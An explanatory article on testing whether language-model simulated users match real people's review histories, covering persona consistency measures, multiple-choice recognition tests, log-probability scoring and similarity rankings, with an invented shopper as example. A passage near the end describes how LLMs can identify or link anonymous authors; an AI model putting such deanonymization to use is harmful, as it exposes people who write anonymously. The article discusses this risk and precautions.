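# Testing whether a language model's simulated user matches the real person's review history

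## What it means for a simulated user to be consistent with a real person

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person who uses a product or service. A researcher or developer gives the model a persona, which is a description or record of the person, and the model answers questions, shops, chats or writes reviews in that person's place. A model can produce a thousand reviews overnight, while real people cost money to recruit and take days to reply. It is harder to establish whether those reviews resemble what the real people would have written, partly because researchers use "consistent" to mean three different things. A simulated user can score well on two of them and still misrepresent the person.

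### Three kinds of persona

*From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing language models, sorts personas by how much they contain about one individual. A demographic persona names a group, such as an occupation, an ethnicity or a personality type. The prompt "You are a mathematician" is enough to specify one, and the model fills in the rest from statistical stereotypes in its training text. A character persona is a well-known figure, real or fictional, who is the subject of biographies, novels or films. An individualized persona comes from one person's data (messages, preferences, past actions) and changes as the data grow. A persona can belong to more than one kind. The survey's example is a Socrates who tutors one student. He is an ancient Greek philosopher (demographic), the famous Socrates (character), and a profile that develops through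 talking with that student (individualized).

An ordinary shopper who has written a few reviews is a clearer test of consistency than "a mathematician" or Socrates, because the model must work from those reviews and the shopper's next review can show that the simulation is wrong. "A mathematician" doesn't refer to a particular person, so there is no one to compare the simulation with. A model may simulate Socrates convincingly just by recalling what others have written.

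In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed 63 persona research papers from 2023 to 2025 and found persona texts ranging from "I am a woman. I have 2 kids" to rows of survey data and real chat logs. The target was an undifferentiated general population in 43% of the papers, and only 35% discussed whether the personas represented anyone.

### What depends on the match

Consistency matters partly because developers can use simulated users to test recommender systems, the software that picks films or products for each customer, before real customers see them. *SimUSER* (2025) describes simulated viewers and readers built for this purpose. Each one combines a persona with habits and tastes drawn from a real person's history. It also has one of three levels of pickiness, set according to that person's average rating, because language models otherwise tend to rate everything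 highly. If the simulated viewers give high ratings to films that their real counterparts would have switched off, the developer picks the wrong system.

Developers also train assistants by having them talk to simulated users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant (Qwen2.5-3B) this way, changing only the simulated user, and had 283 people compare the results. Training with a model that was simply told to role-play a user did not help, since people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time. When the simulator was a model fine-tuned on real users' messages, they preferred the trained assistant 58.1% of the time. On a separate benchmark, persona descriptions improved the role-playing version but did not close the gap with the fine-tuned one.

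An unrealistic simulated user can make a product look better in testing than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks that normally use a simulated customer. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike, which raised the service agents' success rates above those they achieved with people. On a 100-point index of likeness to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

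The same concern arises in survey research. Smith (2026), in the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that digital twins (simulated copies of particular respondents) estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In a chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) also reports that the simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups, a form of stereotyping.

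Most of these figures describe groups of users. A simulated group can match a real one on average even when most of its members are wrong, because the errors cancel. Matching each person's simulated reviews to their real ones is a stricter test, because if every individual is right, the group totals are right too.

### Adherence, self-consistency and fidelity

Dana, an invented shopper, has left five reviews of kitchen goods. These reviews are her history, the evidence a model gets about who she is.

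1. Stand mixer, 3 stars: "Kneads well. Weighs 11 kilos, so it lives on the counter now whether I like it or not."
2. Digital scale, 5 stars: "Checked it against a bag of coins. Spot on. Takes ordinary batteries, thank you."
3. Bread knife, 4 stars: "Cuts. Handle is ugly. I have stopped noticing."
4. Silicone baking mat, 2 stars: "Smelled of tyres at 220. Third wash, still tyres. Sent back."
5. Oven thermometer, 5 stars: "My oven runs 15 degrees cold. Nine years of pale bread explained. Cheap, too."

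Suppose a developer summarizes this as "a home baker who values accuracy, watches the price and writes briefly", and asks a model to play Dana and review an electric kettle with a temperature dial. The model writes: "Accurate temperature control, perfect for yeast. Great value. Five stars." Later the developer asks whether accuracy matters in kitchen tools and whether Dana would buy the kettle again, and the model answers yes to both.

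The model's review fits the description of Dana, so the model passes on persona adherence, which is agreement with the written persona. Its later answers fit the review, so it also passes on self-consistency, which is agreement with its own earlier answers. But the real Dana gave the kettle three stars because it ran four degrees hot and beeped too loudly, so the model fails on fidelity, which is agreement with what the person did.

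No model could have predicted the four degrees, and that matters for the design of a test. But Dana's history does show that she checks a number before she praises it, and that she can take off a star or more for a single annoyance. The simulated Dana praised the accuracy of a dial without checking it.

Recent models are good at adhering to a persona. In *AgentPersonaBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed one trait among hundreds of other details in a profile, then gave the model an everyday task that never mentioned the trait. A model playing a vegan, for instance, had to choose dishes in a questionnaire, keep refusing the animal products an assistant suggested in a chat, and order food on a website and in a desktop app. Across 2,460 tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash acted in line with the trait 84.7% of the time, Opus 5.5 82.9% and GPT-6 Astra 82.1%. When the same trait had to hold in all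 four settings, the pass rate fell to between 37.9% and 64.3%. The profiles are synthetic, though, so there is no real person's behavior to compare with the model's, and even a perfect score would leave fidelity untested.

Using real records does not solve this problem by itself. The simulated shoppers in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) work through shopping sessions that real people recorded, along with their reasons for each step. But the consistency score comes from an LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human rater, which judges whether each simulated step is coherent with the persona. The score does not take into account what the real person clicked next.

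A simulated user can also be consistent with itself without adhering to its persona. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had small open models play chat partners, students and patients, and scored every line with an LLM judge. Their prompt-to-line score is the share of lines that agree with the persona, and their line-to-line score is the share that contradict no earlier line. As a chat partner, Llama-8B-Instruct scored 0.992 line-to-line and 0.619 prompt-to-line, so it almost never contradicted itself, but nearly four in ten of its lines did not fit the persona. Abdulhai and colleagues warn against taking consistent personas for faithful representations of real populations.

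A test of fidelity needs something the person actually said or did. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) prompts an LLM judge to read samples of an author's Yelp reviews and pick which of three new reviews the author most likely wrote. This doesn't test fidelity, because a machine wrote all three and the winner is only the closest imitation.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a more direct comparison. In 19 preregistered studies of people and their digital twins, the researchers compared each twin's answer with its own human's answer to the same question. They used two main scores. Accuracy is one minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range. Correlation, taken across people, measures whether the twins differ from one another in the way the people do. The two scores can differ widely. Suppose people answer 3, 4 and 5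 in equal numbers on a five-point scale and every twin answers 4. The average error is two-thirds of a point on a range of four, so accuracy is 83%, but the twins get no credit for correlation because their answers don't vary.

People do not always give the same answer twice, so a simulated user should not be expected to match a real person 100% of the time. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) cites work by Park and colleagues, who built simulated versions of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. On survey questions withheld from the models, the simulations matched participants' answers 83% as well as the participants matched their own earlier answers. More recently, however, *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a study in which digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were based on.

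Harry and Feng argue, more fundamentally, that a simulated user can be too consistent. They point to a study of Reddit users in which 72 to 74% of the variation in trait-related behaviour, measurement noise included, lay within each person rather than between people. In their own tests, models with a fixed persona behaved almost identically in every situation, far more so than real people do. They also prove, under two stated assumptions, that no fixed persona, however detailed, can reproduce how a particular person responds to a change of situation. This probably matters less for reviews than for, say, evacuation warnings, because reviewing a kettle is much the same situation as reviewing a scale. Still, a high self-consistency score does not necessarily mean that a simulated user matches the real person.

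### The self-anchored diagnostic

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test of self-consistency in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*. They wanted to evaluate personas inferred from a single anonymous chat, where nobody knows the user's real personality. So they had each persona describe itself once and act twice, and used the self-description as the reference point for comparison.

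The self-description is a Likert questionnaire on which the model rates its agreement with 18 statements from a standard personality inventory. The statements cover six traits: assertiveness, respectfulness, productiveness, emotional volatility, intellectual curiosity and creative imagination. The model completes the questionnaire five times in shuffled order, and the median is the result. Next it chooses what to do in 30 everyday situations, where each option has a preset score. Finally it answers 18 open questions about concrete behaviour, and an LLM judge (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) scores each answer three times against a rubric.

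Each persona then has three profiles on the same six traits, all on a scale from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues compare the self-report scores *x* with the behaviour scores *y* by Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left(\frac{x_k-m_x}{s_x}\right)\left(\frac{y_k-m_y}{s_y}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of scores in each set, *m* and *s* are a set's mean and standard deviation, and *k* runs either over the six traits of one persona or over all the personas for one trait. A value of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together in an exact linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation. Differences in level do not affect the correlation, so a persona that rates itself 1, 2 and 3 on three traits but acts like a 3, 4 and 5 still gets a correlation of 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report Lin's concordance coefficient, which is lower when scores are shifted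 in this way.

They ran four open-weight models (GLM-5.1, Hy3-preview, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b) on three sets of personas. The first set held 40 fictional characters and 35 public figures from the Personality Database, a site where the public votes on personalities. The second held 100 conversations from WildChat and the third held 100 from LMSYS, both collections of real chats with language models. For each trait, the table gives the average correlation between self-report and behaviour, with concordance in brackets.

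| Personas | Scenario choices | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Personality Database (75) | 0.80 (0.75) | 0.71 (0.59) |
| WildChat (100) | 0.79 (0.72) | 0.67 (0.49) |
| LMSYS (100) | 0.69 (0.61) | 0.59 (0.42) |

These high figures could reflect the model's general manner rather than the persona, so Zhang and colleagues compared each persona's behaviour with every persona's self-report. Among the 75 well-known personas, the persona's own self-report was the best match for its scenario choices 15% of the time and for its open answers 10% of the time, compared with 1.3% by chance. Some of the signal therefore does come from the persona. In most cases, though, another persona's self-report fitted better, which is perhaps unsurprising when a whole personality is reduced to six numbers.

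For the well-known personas, behaviour can also be compared with the public's ratings. When the models were given only raw dialogue, behaviour correlated with self-report at 0.65 to 0.78, depending on the model, but with the public's ratings at only 0.47 to 0.55. Part of that gap may come from noise in the public's votes, which cover five broad dimensions rather than these six traits. Part may also arise because the same model produced both the self-report and the behaviour, so its habits affected both. Zhang and colleagues could not separate these two explanations.

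Zhang and colleagues found that a profile extracted from a chat generally gave higher self-consistency than the chat itself. For Hy3-preview on WildChat, a free-text description raised the correlation from 0.74 to 0.88. The summary may make scattered clues easier to use. Or it may discard what was individual and leave a simpler person who is easier to simulate, in which case self-consistency could rise while fidelity falls. The diagnostic cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they write that a high correlation "does not establish human fidelity or downstream utility".

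### Four reviews of a kettle

To test fidelity, the tester needs Dana's real review of the kettle, called the held-out review because it is kept from the model until the test. The other three candidates below are distractors, which are reviews of the same kettle by other people.

- A, 5 stars: "I bake every weekend and this is a game changer for yeast! Perfect temperature every time and it looks gorgeous on the counter."
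- B, 3 stars: "Set it to 80, got 84. Fine for tea. Beeps like a lorry reversing and you cannot turn it off."
- C, 3 stars: "Decent kettle for the price. Boils fast but the lid is stiff and it gets heavy when full. Might buy again on sale."
- D, 1 star: "Leaked. Base soaked. Returned."

Dana wrote B. A model that relied only on the baking would tend to choose A, and one that relied only on the clipped sentences might well choose D, which also ends with a return, like her review of the baking mat. C has the same star rating as B and mentions price and weight, as Dana has done, but it contains no measurement and none of her dry humour.

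In the recognition test, the tester gives the model Dana's five past reviews, tells it to answer as Dana, and asks, "Which of these four kettle reviews did you write?" The only correct answer is B, the review Dana wrote, and random guessing would pick it one time in four.

In the generation test, the model receives the same five reviews and writes a review of the kettle as Dana. The tester then compares that text with real reviews by Dana and by other people to see whether it can be traced to her. The model still has to guess that this kettle runs four degrees hot, because nothing in the history could reveal it. A poor match may therefore reflect that missing fact as much as a misreading of Dana.

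## Asking the simulated user which review is its own

The recognition test is a multiple-choice question in which Dana's kettle review is the one right answer. No published study seems to test a simulated user with exactly this question about reviews, so the protocol below combines methods from several similar studies. The closest uses social media replies instead of reviews.

### Building the question

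For each person in the test, the tester goes through six steps:

1. Sort the person's reviews by date and choose a cut-off. The reviews before it become the history.
2. Hold out the first review after the cut-off.
3. Add distractors, here three reviews of the same product by other people.
4. Shuffle the four candidates and label them A to D.
5. Give the model the history, tell it that it is this person, and ask which of the four reviews it wrote.
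6. Mark the answer right or wrong, and compare the share of right answers with the chance level of one in four.

Splitting by date prevents later reviews from revealing the answer. For example, if Dana next buys a probe thermometer and writes that it "agrees with me about the kettle", a model that has read this line can look for the candidate that complains about temperature. Step 2 uses a fixed rule because testers who choose freely tend to pick reviews that sound typical of the person. The question's difficulty depends largely on the distractors, since a model can rule out a poor one by topic or star rating alone.

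A prompt in *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) could be used for step 5 with small changes. It tells the model that it is a particular Reddit user, presents that user's reviews as the model's "OWN past memories, reviews, and opinions", and asks it to choose between two products, option A and option B. In the recognition test, the options would be reviews instead.

*Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's choice can depend on an option's position in the list, so shuffling matters. In a stricter version, the tester asks each question four times and rotates the candidates so that every review appears once in every position. A model that always answers "A" then scores exactly 25%. The four answers about one person aren't independent, so the tester should average them before doing any statistics.

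Showing one review at a time and asking, "Did you write this?" can fail because some models say yes to nearly everything. In *AIDBench*, Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024) asked models whether two newspaper articles had the same author, without using a persona. Half the pairs did. Baichuan2-turbo identified 97.3% of the same-author pairs, but only 51.0% of the pairs it labelled as same-author were correct. A four-way choice removes this problem because the model has to reject three candidates every time.

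### What 90 right answers out of 200 mean

Suppose the tester puts 200 people through the test and the model picks the right review for 90 of them. That is an accuracy of 45%, against a chance level of 25%. A model that guessed would get 50 right on average, though luck would push the number up or down. The standard error gives the typical size of that movement. For *n* people and a chance level of *p*₀ = 1/*k* with *k* candidates, it is

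$$SE_0=\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times 0.75}{200}}=0.031$$

or about six people in 200. The z-score counts how many standard errors lie between the result and chance:

$$z=\frac{0.45-0.25}{0.031}\approx 6.5$$

Guessing would almost never produce a gap that large with 200 people. With 20 people, 45% would be nine right answers, and a guessing model would get at least nine right about 4% of the time.

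The z-score only rules out guessing, so the measure of how good the model is remains its 45% accuracy. Putting that accuracy into the same formula gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and so a 95% interval from 38% to 52%. We can also suppose that the model knows the answer for some people and guesses for the rest. Knowing 53 answers and guessing the other 147 would give about 90 right. On that assumption, the model recognized roughly a quarter of the people it was playing.

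One right answer about Dana means little, because a guess would be right one time in four. To judge a single simulated user, the tester needs several held-out reviews by the same person. Five right answers out of eight would be reasonable evidence, since guessing does that well less than 3% of the time.

### Two candidates or ten

Accuracy falls as candidates are added, even if the model is no worse at identifying authors. In an extreme case, Habib and colleagues gave small open models a blog post and a list of author labels, with no writing samples to compare it against. Gemma-2-9B scored 43.3% with three authors and 8.0% with fifteen. There were ten posts per author, so the number of correct answers barely changed, from about 13 out of 30 to 12 out of 150. Guessing would get 10 right on average in both cases.

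The obvious correction is to rescale the accuracy *a* so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$a_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{a-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

This helps, but it doesn't make tests of different sizes equivalent. Suppose a model scores every review for how much it sounds like Dana and picks the highest. Her real reviews score higher on average, but each outscores any one distractor only 70% of the time. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, the results are as follows.

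| Candidates | Chance | Accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| 4 | 25% | 47% | 29% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 18% |

The model is equally good in every row, but each extra distractor adds another chance that a stranger's review will sound more like Dana than her own does. Accuracies from two tests are therefore comparable only if the tests have the same number of candidates and the same method of choosing distractors.

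Chance accuracy can also differ from 1/*k*. In one of Wen and colleagues' tasks, the model sees 20 papers, ten by each of two authors. One paper is the target, and the model picks another by the same author from the remaining 19. Nine of those are correct, so random guessing succeeds 47.4% of the time rather than 50%.

### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

The tester can also skip the question and compute how likely the model is to write each candidate review, given Dana's history and the name of the kettle. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a review gives the probability that the model would write exactly that text. The products are tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which gives the review's log-probability.

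Picking the candidate with the highest log-probability is a mistake, as some invented figures for the four kettle reviews show.

| Candidate | Tokens | With Dana's history | Per token | Without her history | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (game changer) | 25 | −70 | −2.8 | −69 | −1 |
| B (Dana's) | 26 | −91 | −3.5 | −101 | +10 |
| C (decent kettle) | 26 | −65 | −2.5 | −67 | +2 |
| D (leaked) | 8 | −32 | −4.0 | −36 | +4 |

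The highest log-probability with Dana's history belongs to D, only because it is the shortest review. Averaging per token removes that advantage, and then C wins because it is the blandest. B has an unusual comparison with a reversing lorry, which makes it improbable from anyone. The useful figure is in the last column, the amount by which her history raises the probability of each text:

$$\text{gain}(r)=\log P(r\mid\text{history, product})-\log P(r\mid\text{product})$$

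With natural logarithms, a gain of 10 means that Dana's history makes B about 22,000 times more likely than it was before.

There is a good reason to use the gain. Suppose exactly one of the four reviews is Dana's, and each is equally likely to be hers beforehand. If she wrote B, then strangers wrote A, C and D, and the probability of seeing these four texts is

$$P(B\mid\text{Dana})\times P(A\mid\text{stranger})\times P(C\mid\text{stranger})\times P(D\mid\text{stranger})$$

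The expressions for the other candidates have the same form. Dividing each one by the probability that strangers wrote all four texts leaves *P*(*r* | Dana) / *P*(*r* | stranger) for each candidate *r*. The gain is the logarithm of that ratio, with *P*(*r* | stranger) computed using the prompt without a history.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, proposed the same correction for ordinary multiple-choice questions. In one of their examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. Dividing each answer's probability by its probability without the question makes up for this. They also found that a model's probabilities are erratic without any context, so the baseline prompt should still introduce a kettle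 review and leave out only the history.

The correction beats per-token averaging on some tasks but not others. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on a set of science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%, while averaging reached 43.8%. But on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how a passage continues, averaging scored 77.2% and the correction 53.5%. A review is probably more like a continued passage than a short answer, so the tester should compare both rules on a separate group of people before the real test.

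Length can also distort the corrected scores. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, measured how much a sample of someone's writing helps a model predict another text. The sample helped most with the first few tokens, which favoured short texts. They used samples from other writers as an alternative baseline. This requires a supply of similar texts, which they consider a serious limitation in real-world use, but someone testing 200 simulated reviewers already has 199 other histories for each one.

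No correction is needed when comparing possible authors of the same text. In *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution*, Hu, Zheng and Huang (2024) gave a model one text by a known author, added a line announcing another text by the same author, and measured the probability of an anonymous text. They repeated this for each possible author. In their example, a review of a documentary has a log-probability of −958.41 after one film reviewer's text and −964.51 after another's. If both reviewers were equally likely beforehand, the difference of 6.1 makes the first about 450 times as likely as the second. With ten possible authors, the method was correct 85% of the time on film reviews and blogs using Llama-3-70B.

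The same method clearly beat asking a model who the author was. A simulated user that fails the multiple-choice question may therefore still have picked up something about the person that doesn't show in its answers. Probability scoring can detect this, but the tester needs access to the model's token probabilities, which usually means using an open-weight model.

### The closest published tests

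*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the recognition test. It gave models about 15 past posts from each of 2,000 users of a Chinese microblog, along with a new post to answer. Answering as the user, the model chose among four shuffled replies, one written by the user and three by other people in response to similar posts. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 53.9% of the time, GPT-5-Chat 46.9% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 34.9%, against 25% by chance.

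These scores may overstate the models' ability. Du and colleagues started with 8,045 cases and kept those in which the real reply differed most from the distractors on an automatic measure of similarity. A random sample would probably be harder. Three expert annotators also attempted 50 of the questions. They averaged 64% and GPT-5-Chat scored 60%, a difference of two questions, which is far too small to show that people are better at this.

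*AIDBench* has a task that uses actual reviews but no role-play. The model reads one text and decides which of two others has the same author. Wen and colleagues drew their film reviews from 62 IMDb users and ran 200 questions three times. GPT-4-turbo was right 75.8% of the time, GPT-3.5-turbo 69.0%, Kimi 63.5% and Baichuan2-turbo 56.3%, where guessing gives 50%. On newspaper articles chosen so that the two texts by the same author had different topics, GPT-4-turbo was right 70.0% of the time, but the other three scored between 53.7% and 58.3%. The weaker models may have relied largely on topic to match the reviews. All four models date from 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

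*SimUSER* tests its simulated users on products instead of texts. Each of 1,000 agents, running on GPT-4o-mini, received 20 items and had to say which ones its human counterpart had interacted with. For every item the person had interacted with, the list included one, three or nine that they had not. Recall is the share of the items from the person's history that the agent picked out.

| Familiar to unfamiliar items | MovieLens (films) | Amazon (books) | Steam (games) |
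|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1:3 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 1:9 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

Extra distractors automatically lower the score in a forced choice, but they don't have to here, because the agent can say yes to any number of items. Tossing a coin for each item would give a recall of 0.5 in every row. When most of the list was unfamiliar, the agents seem to have become less likely to say yes, or worse at telling the items apart.

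For films at 1:9, *SimUSER* reports that 84% of the items the agents picked were right. Together with a recall of 0.35, that implies an overall accuracy of about 93%, but the paper reports 68%. The scores must involve some other way of counting or averaging, so the direction of the fall is more reliable than its size.

*SimUSER* also uses a comparison with other people to choose the persona in the first place. The model writes five possible personas for user *u*, each with an age, a personality and an occupation. Then it plays each persona *p* and rates samples of *u*'s past interactions and samples of other users' interactions. The score is

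$$s(p,u)=\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{own}}R_p(a)\;-\sum_{b\,\in\,\text{others}}R_p(b)$$

where *R*ₚ is the model's rating of a sample while it plays *p*. The first sum covers the user's own samples and the second covers other people's. The persona with the highest score wins. Subtracting the second sum does the same job as subtracting the baseline in the gain. A persona that "enjoys a good story" fits Dana's reading history, but it fits everyone else's too, so it scores close to zero. Anyone who selects personas this way must keep the held-out review out of the selection, or the test will reward the persona for fitting an answer it has already seen.

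### Recognizing a review without being able to write it

The evidence suggests that a model can recognize Dana's review without being able to write it. When Du and colleagues had the models write the microblog replies themselves, and a GPT-5 judge made the four-way choice based on those replies, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 53.9% to 37.5% and GPT-5-Chat's from 46.9% to 38.7%. For reviews, *Few-Shot and Training-Free Review Generation via Conversational Prompting* (2025) found that texts written from an ordinary prompt matched their supposed author no better than random ranking would, even with GPT-4.1.

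The recognition test gives the model details it would have to guess if it were writing the review, so the model only has to recognize that they suit someone who weighs coins to check a scale. Probability scoring is closer to writing because it measures how likely the model is to produce the text. But even if Dana's history makes her review 22,000 times more likely, the review may still be so improbable that the model would never write anything like it.

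A model may be able to recognize a person's review without simulating that person. The models in *AIDBench* and in Hu and colleagues' work compared texts without playing anyone. The tester can check for this by running a second version of the test with the same histories and candidates but a neutral question: "One person wrote these five reviews. Which of these four did the same person write?" If the model scores 45% on both versions, telling it to be Dana made no measurable difference, and the 45% reflects its skill at comparing authors.

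Some models can identify a writer without the history. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested whether models could name a text's author from the text alone, with no candidates, writing samples or web access. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, although the reviewers' identities had never been public. It also named the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. A model like this might pick the right candidate because it recognizes the writer from its training data. The risk is smaller for someone like Dana, who has written only a handful of reviews. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, identified none of the Reddit accounts that had no earlier activity in the forum where the comment appeared.

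The skill that the recognition test measures can also expose people who write anonymously. For example, Dana may have reviewed a kettle under her own name and a clinic under a pseudonym. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) showed that language models can link separate profiles of the same person, even from opinions about films alone. The links are much easier to find when the profiles discuss more of the same films. They are harder to find in a larger pool of candidates, but the success rate falls slowly as the pool grows.

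Removing names from review histories therefore gives limited protection. The protection from wrong guesses is also limited, because the strongest models' stated confidence is a useful guide to which guesses are right. When Fable 5.2 put its confidence at 25% or more, it named the correct author 87% of the time. Desai and colleagues took precautions with the conference reviews that would also suit a test of simulated users. Hal Daumé III, a former programme co-chair of the conference, ran all the experiments on those reviews himself so that his co-authors never saw them, and the paper gives only aggregate results.

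## Tracing a generated review back to its supposed author

In the generation test, the model writes a kettle review as Dana, using her review history and a description of the kettle. The survey *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (2025) points out that only the person concerned can say for certain whether a personalized text suits them. A tester who cannot ask Dana must instead measure how close the generated review is to the one she actually wrote.

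A similarity score means little without a comparison, and the obvious one is with other customers who reviewed the same kettle. If the simulated review is no more similar to Dana's real review than a review by one of those customers picked at random, the score gives no evidence that the model used her history.

### Measuring closeness

ROUGE-L measures shared wording. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has *L* words and the two texts have *m* and *n* words, the usual version of the score is

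$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Dana wrote "Beeps like a lorry reversing" (five words). Suppose the model writes "Beeps far too loudly, like a car reversing" (eight words). The shared sequence is "beeps like a reversing" (four words), so the score is 2 × 4 / (5 + 8), or 0.62. If the model had written "The alarm is deafening", it would have made the same complaint and scored 0. "Not fine for tea" scores 0.86 against Dana's "Fine for tea", although it means the opposite.

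BERTScore is designed to measure shared meaning. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers that depends on the word's meaning in context. The score pairs each word with its most similar counterpart in the other text, then averages these similarities in both directions. Suppose we compare "too loud" in one review with "very noisy" in another. If "too" and "very" have a similarity of 0.90, and "loud" and "noisy" 0.94, the BERTScore for the two phrases is 0.92, while their ROUGE-L is 0 because they share no words.

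Both scores mix what a review says with how its author writes, and an authorship model is meant to separate the two. *PREF* (2025) also warns that word-overlap scores agree only weakly with human judgement when many answers would be equally good, as with a kettle review.

### Turning closeness into a rank

To find out whether a score is high for this kettle, the tester scores the generated review and every other customer's review against Dana's, then ranks them by score. If the generated review ranks first, it is closer to Dana's than any other customer's is.

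Two numbers summarize the ranks for a whole group of people. Hit@5 is the share of people whose generated review ranks in the top five. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average of one divided by the rank. If three simulated shoppers rank 1st, 4th and 20th, Hit@5 is two out of three, or 67%, and

$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{20}\right)=0.43$$

MRR is most sensitive to changes at the very top of the ranking. Moving the last shopper from 20th to 10th would add less than 0.02, while a move from 2nd to 1st would add 0.17.

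The chance level depends on how many reviews the product has. A text placed at random would reach the top five about 8% of the time with 60 other reviews, and 83% of the time with five others.

### A test with 1,600 shoppers

Genki Kusano ran this test on Amazon customers in *Few-Shot and Training-Free Review Generation via Conversational Prompting* (September 2025). The sample had 200 customers in each of eight categories, including films, music, groceries and electronics. Kusano held out each customer's latest review and used the five before it as the history. Every product had at least five reviews by other people, and the median product had about 60.

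The ordinary prompt contained the whole history in one message, with a description of each product but no star ratings, and an instruction to write as the customer. The conversational prompt arranged the same five reviews as a chat in which the model had already been writing as this customer. It opened with a message containing the oldest review. For each later product, there was a request for a review, then the customer's real review presented as the model's reply, then praise for the reply as just right. In a longer version, each real review came after a rejected first attempt, which was actually another customer's review of the same product.

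With GPT-4.1-mini and all 1,600 customers, the average scores against the real held-out review were as follows.

| Text compared with the customer's own review | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Least similar review by another customer | 0.036 | 0.803 |
| Random review by another customer | 0.121 | 0.845 |
| Generated, ordinary prompt | 0.133 | 0.848 |
| Generated, conversational prompt | 0.154 | 0.857 |
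| Generated, conversational prompt with rejected reviews | 0.161 | 0.861 |
| Most similar review by another customer | 0.226 | 0.873 |

The BERTScores need to be read against the reference rows, because a score of 0.848 is only slightly above the 0.845 that a random stranger gets. The ordinary prompt barely beat the random stranger on either measure. The conversational prompt did better in all eight categories but remained well short of the most similar stranger. That standard is demanding because the stranger's review is picked with hindsight as the best of dozens.

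In one example, a customer's history consisted of short, friendly remarks about singers' voices. The customer's real review of a Moody Blues collection was just as simple, saying in 25 words that the band had a distinctive sound and the album was good. The ordinary prompt produced about 100 words on the band's career, its hit songs and the booklet, with a BERTScore of 0.861. The conversational prompt produced 41 words that began with the band's sound and scored 0.913, though it also praised the remastering and the booklet, which weren't typical topics for this customer. In this case, at least, much of the improvement came from writing less and more plainly.

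Kusano also varied the length of the history, using 400 of the customers. As the history grew from two reviews to ten, the conversational prompt's ROUGE-L score rose from 0.141 to 0.165. The ordinary prompt's score rose only from 0.130 to 0.139, and its BERTScore stayed at 0.848, so extra reviews helped the model little when they came in one block. GPT-4.1-mini with the conversational prompt also scored higher than the more expensive GPT-4.1 with the ordinary one, so the layout mattered more than the choice between these models.

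The ranking test used the same 400 customers. This table gives Hit@5, for which a random stranger's review scored 16.7%.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Conversational | With rejected reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 17.2% | 35.0% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.2% | 46.8% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.0% | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.8% | 41.5% | 48.2% |

MRR shows the same pattern. For GPT-4.1, it rose from 0.140 with the ordinary prompt to 0.303 with the conversational one, compared with 0.112 for a random stranger. Kusano left the fifth model, o4-mini, out of the ranking because the conversational prompt had hardly improved its reviews.

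These large gains don't quite show that the reviews can be traced to their supposed authors. The ranking tests whether the generated text is closer to Dana's review than other customers' reviews are. A short, plain text such as "Heats fast, works well, bit noisy" might pass that test and be just as close to everyone else's reviews. The tester can check for this by sorting all the real reviews by their closeness to the generated text and seeing where Dana's ranks. If the text resembles everyone's reviews equally, hers will land in a random position. Kusano did not do this or repeat the test with another customer's history, so part of the gain may come from the generated text sounding more like a customer in general.

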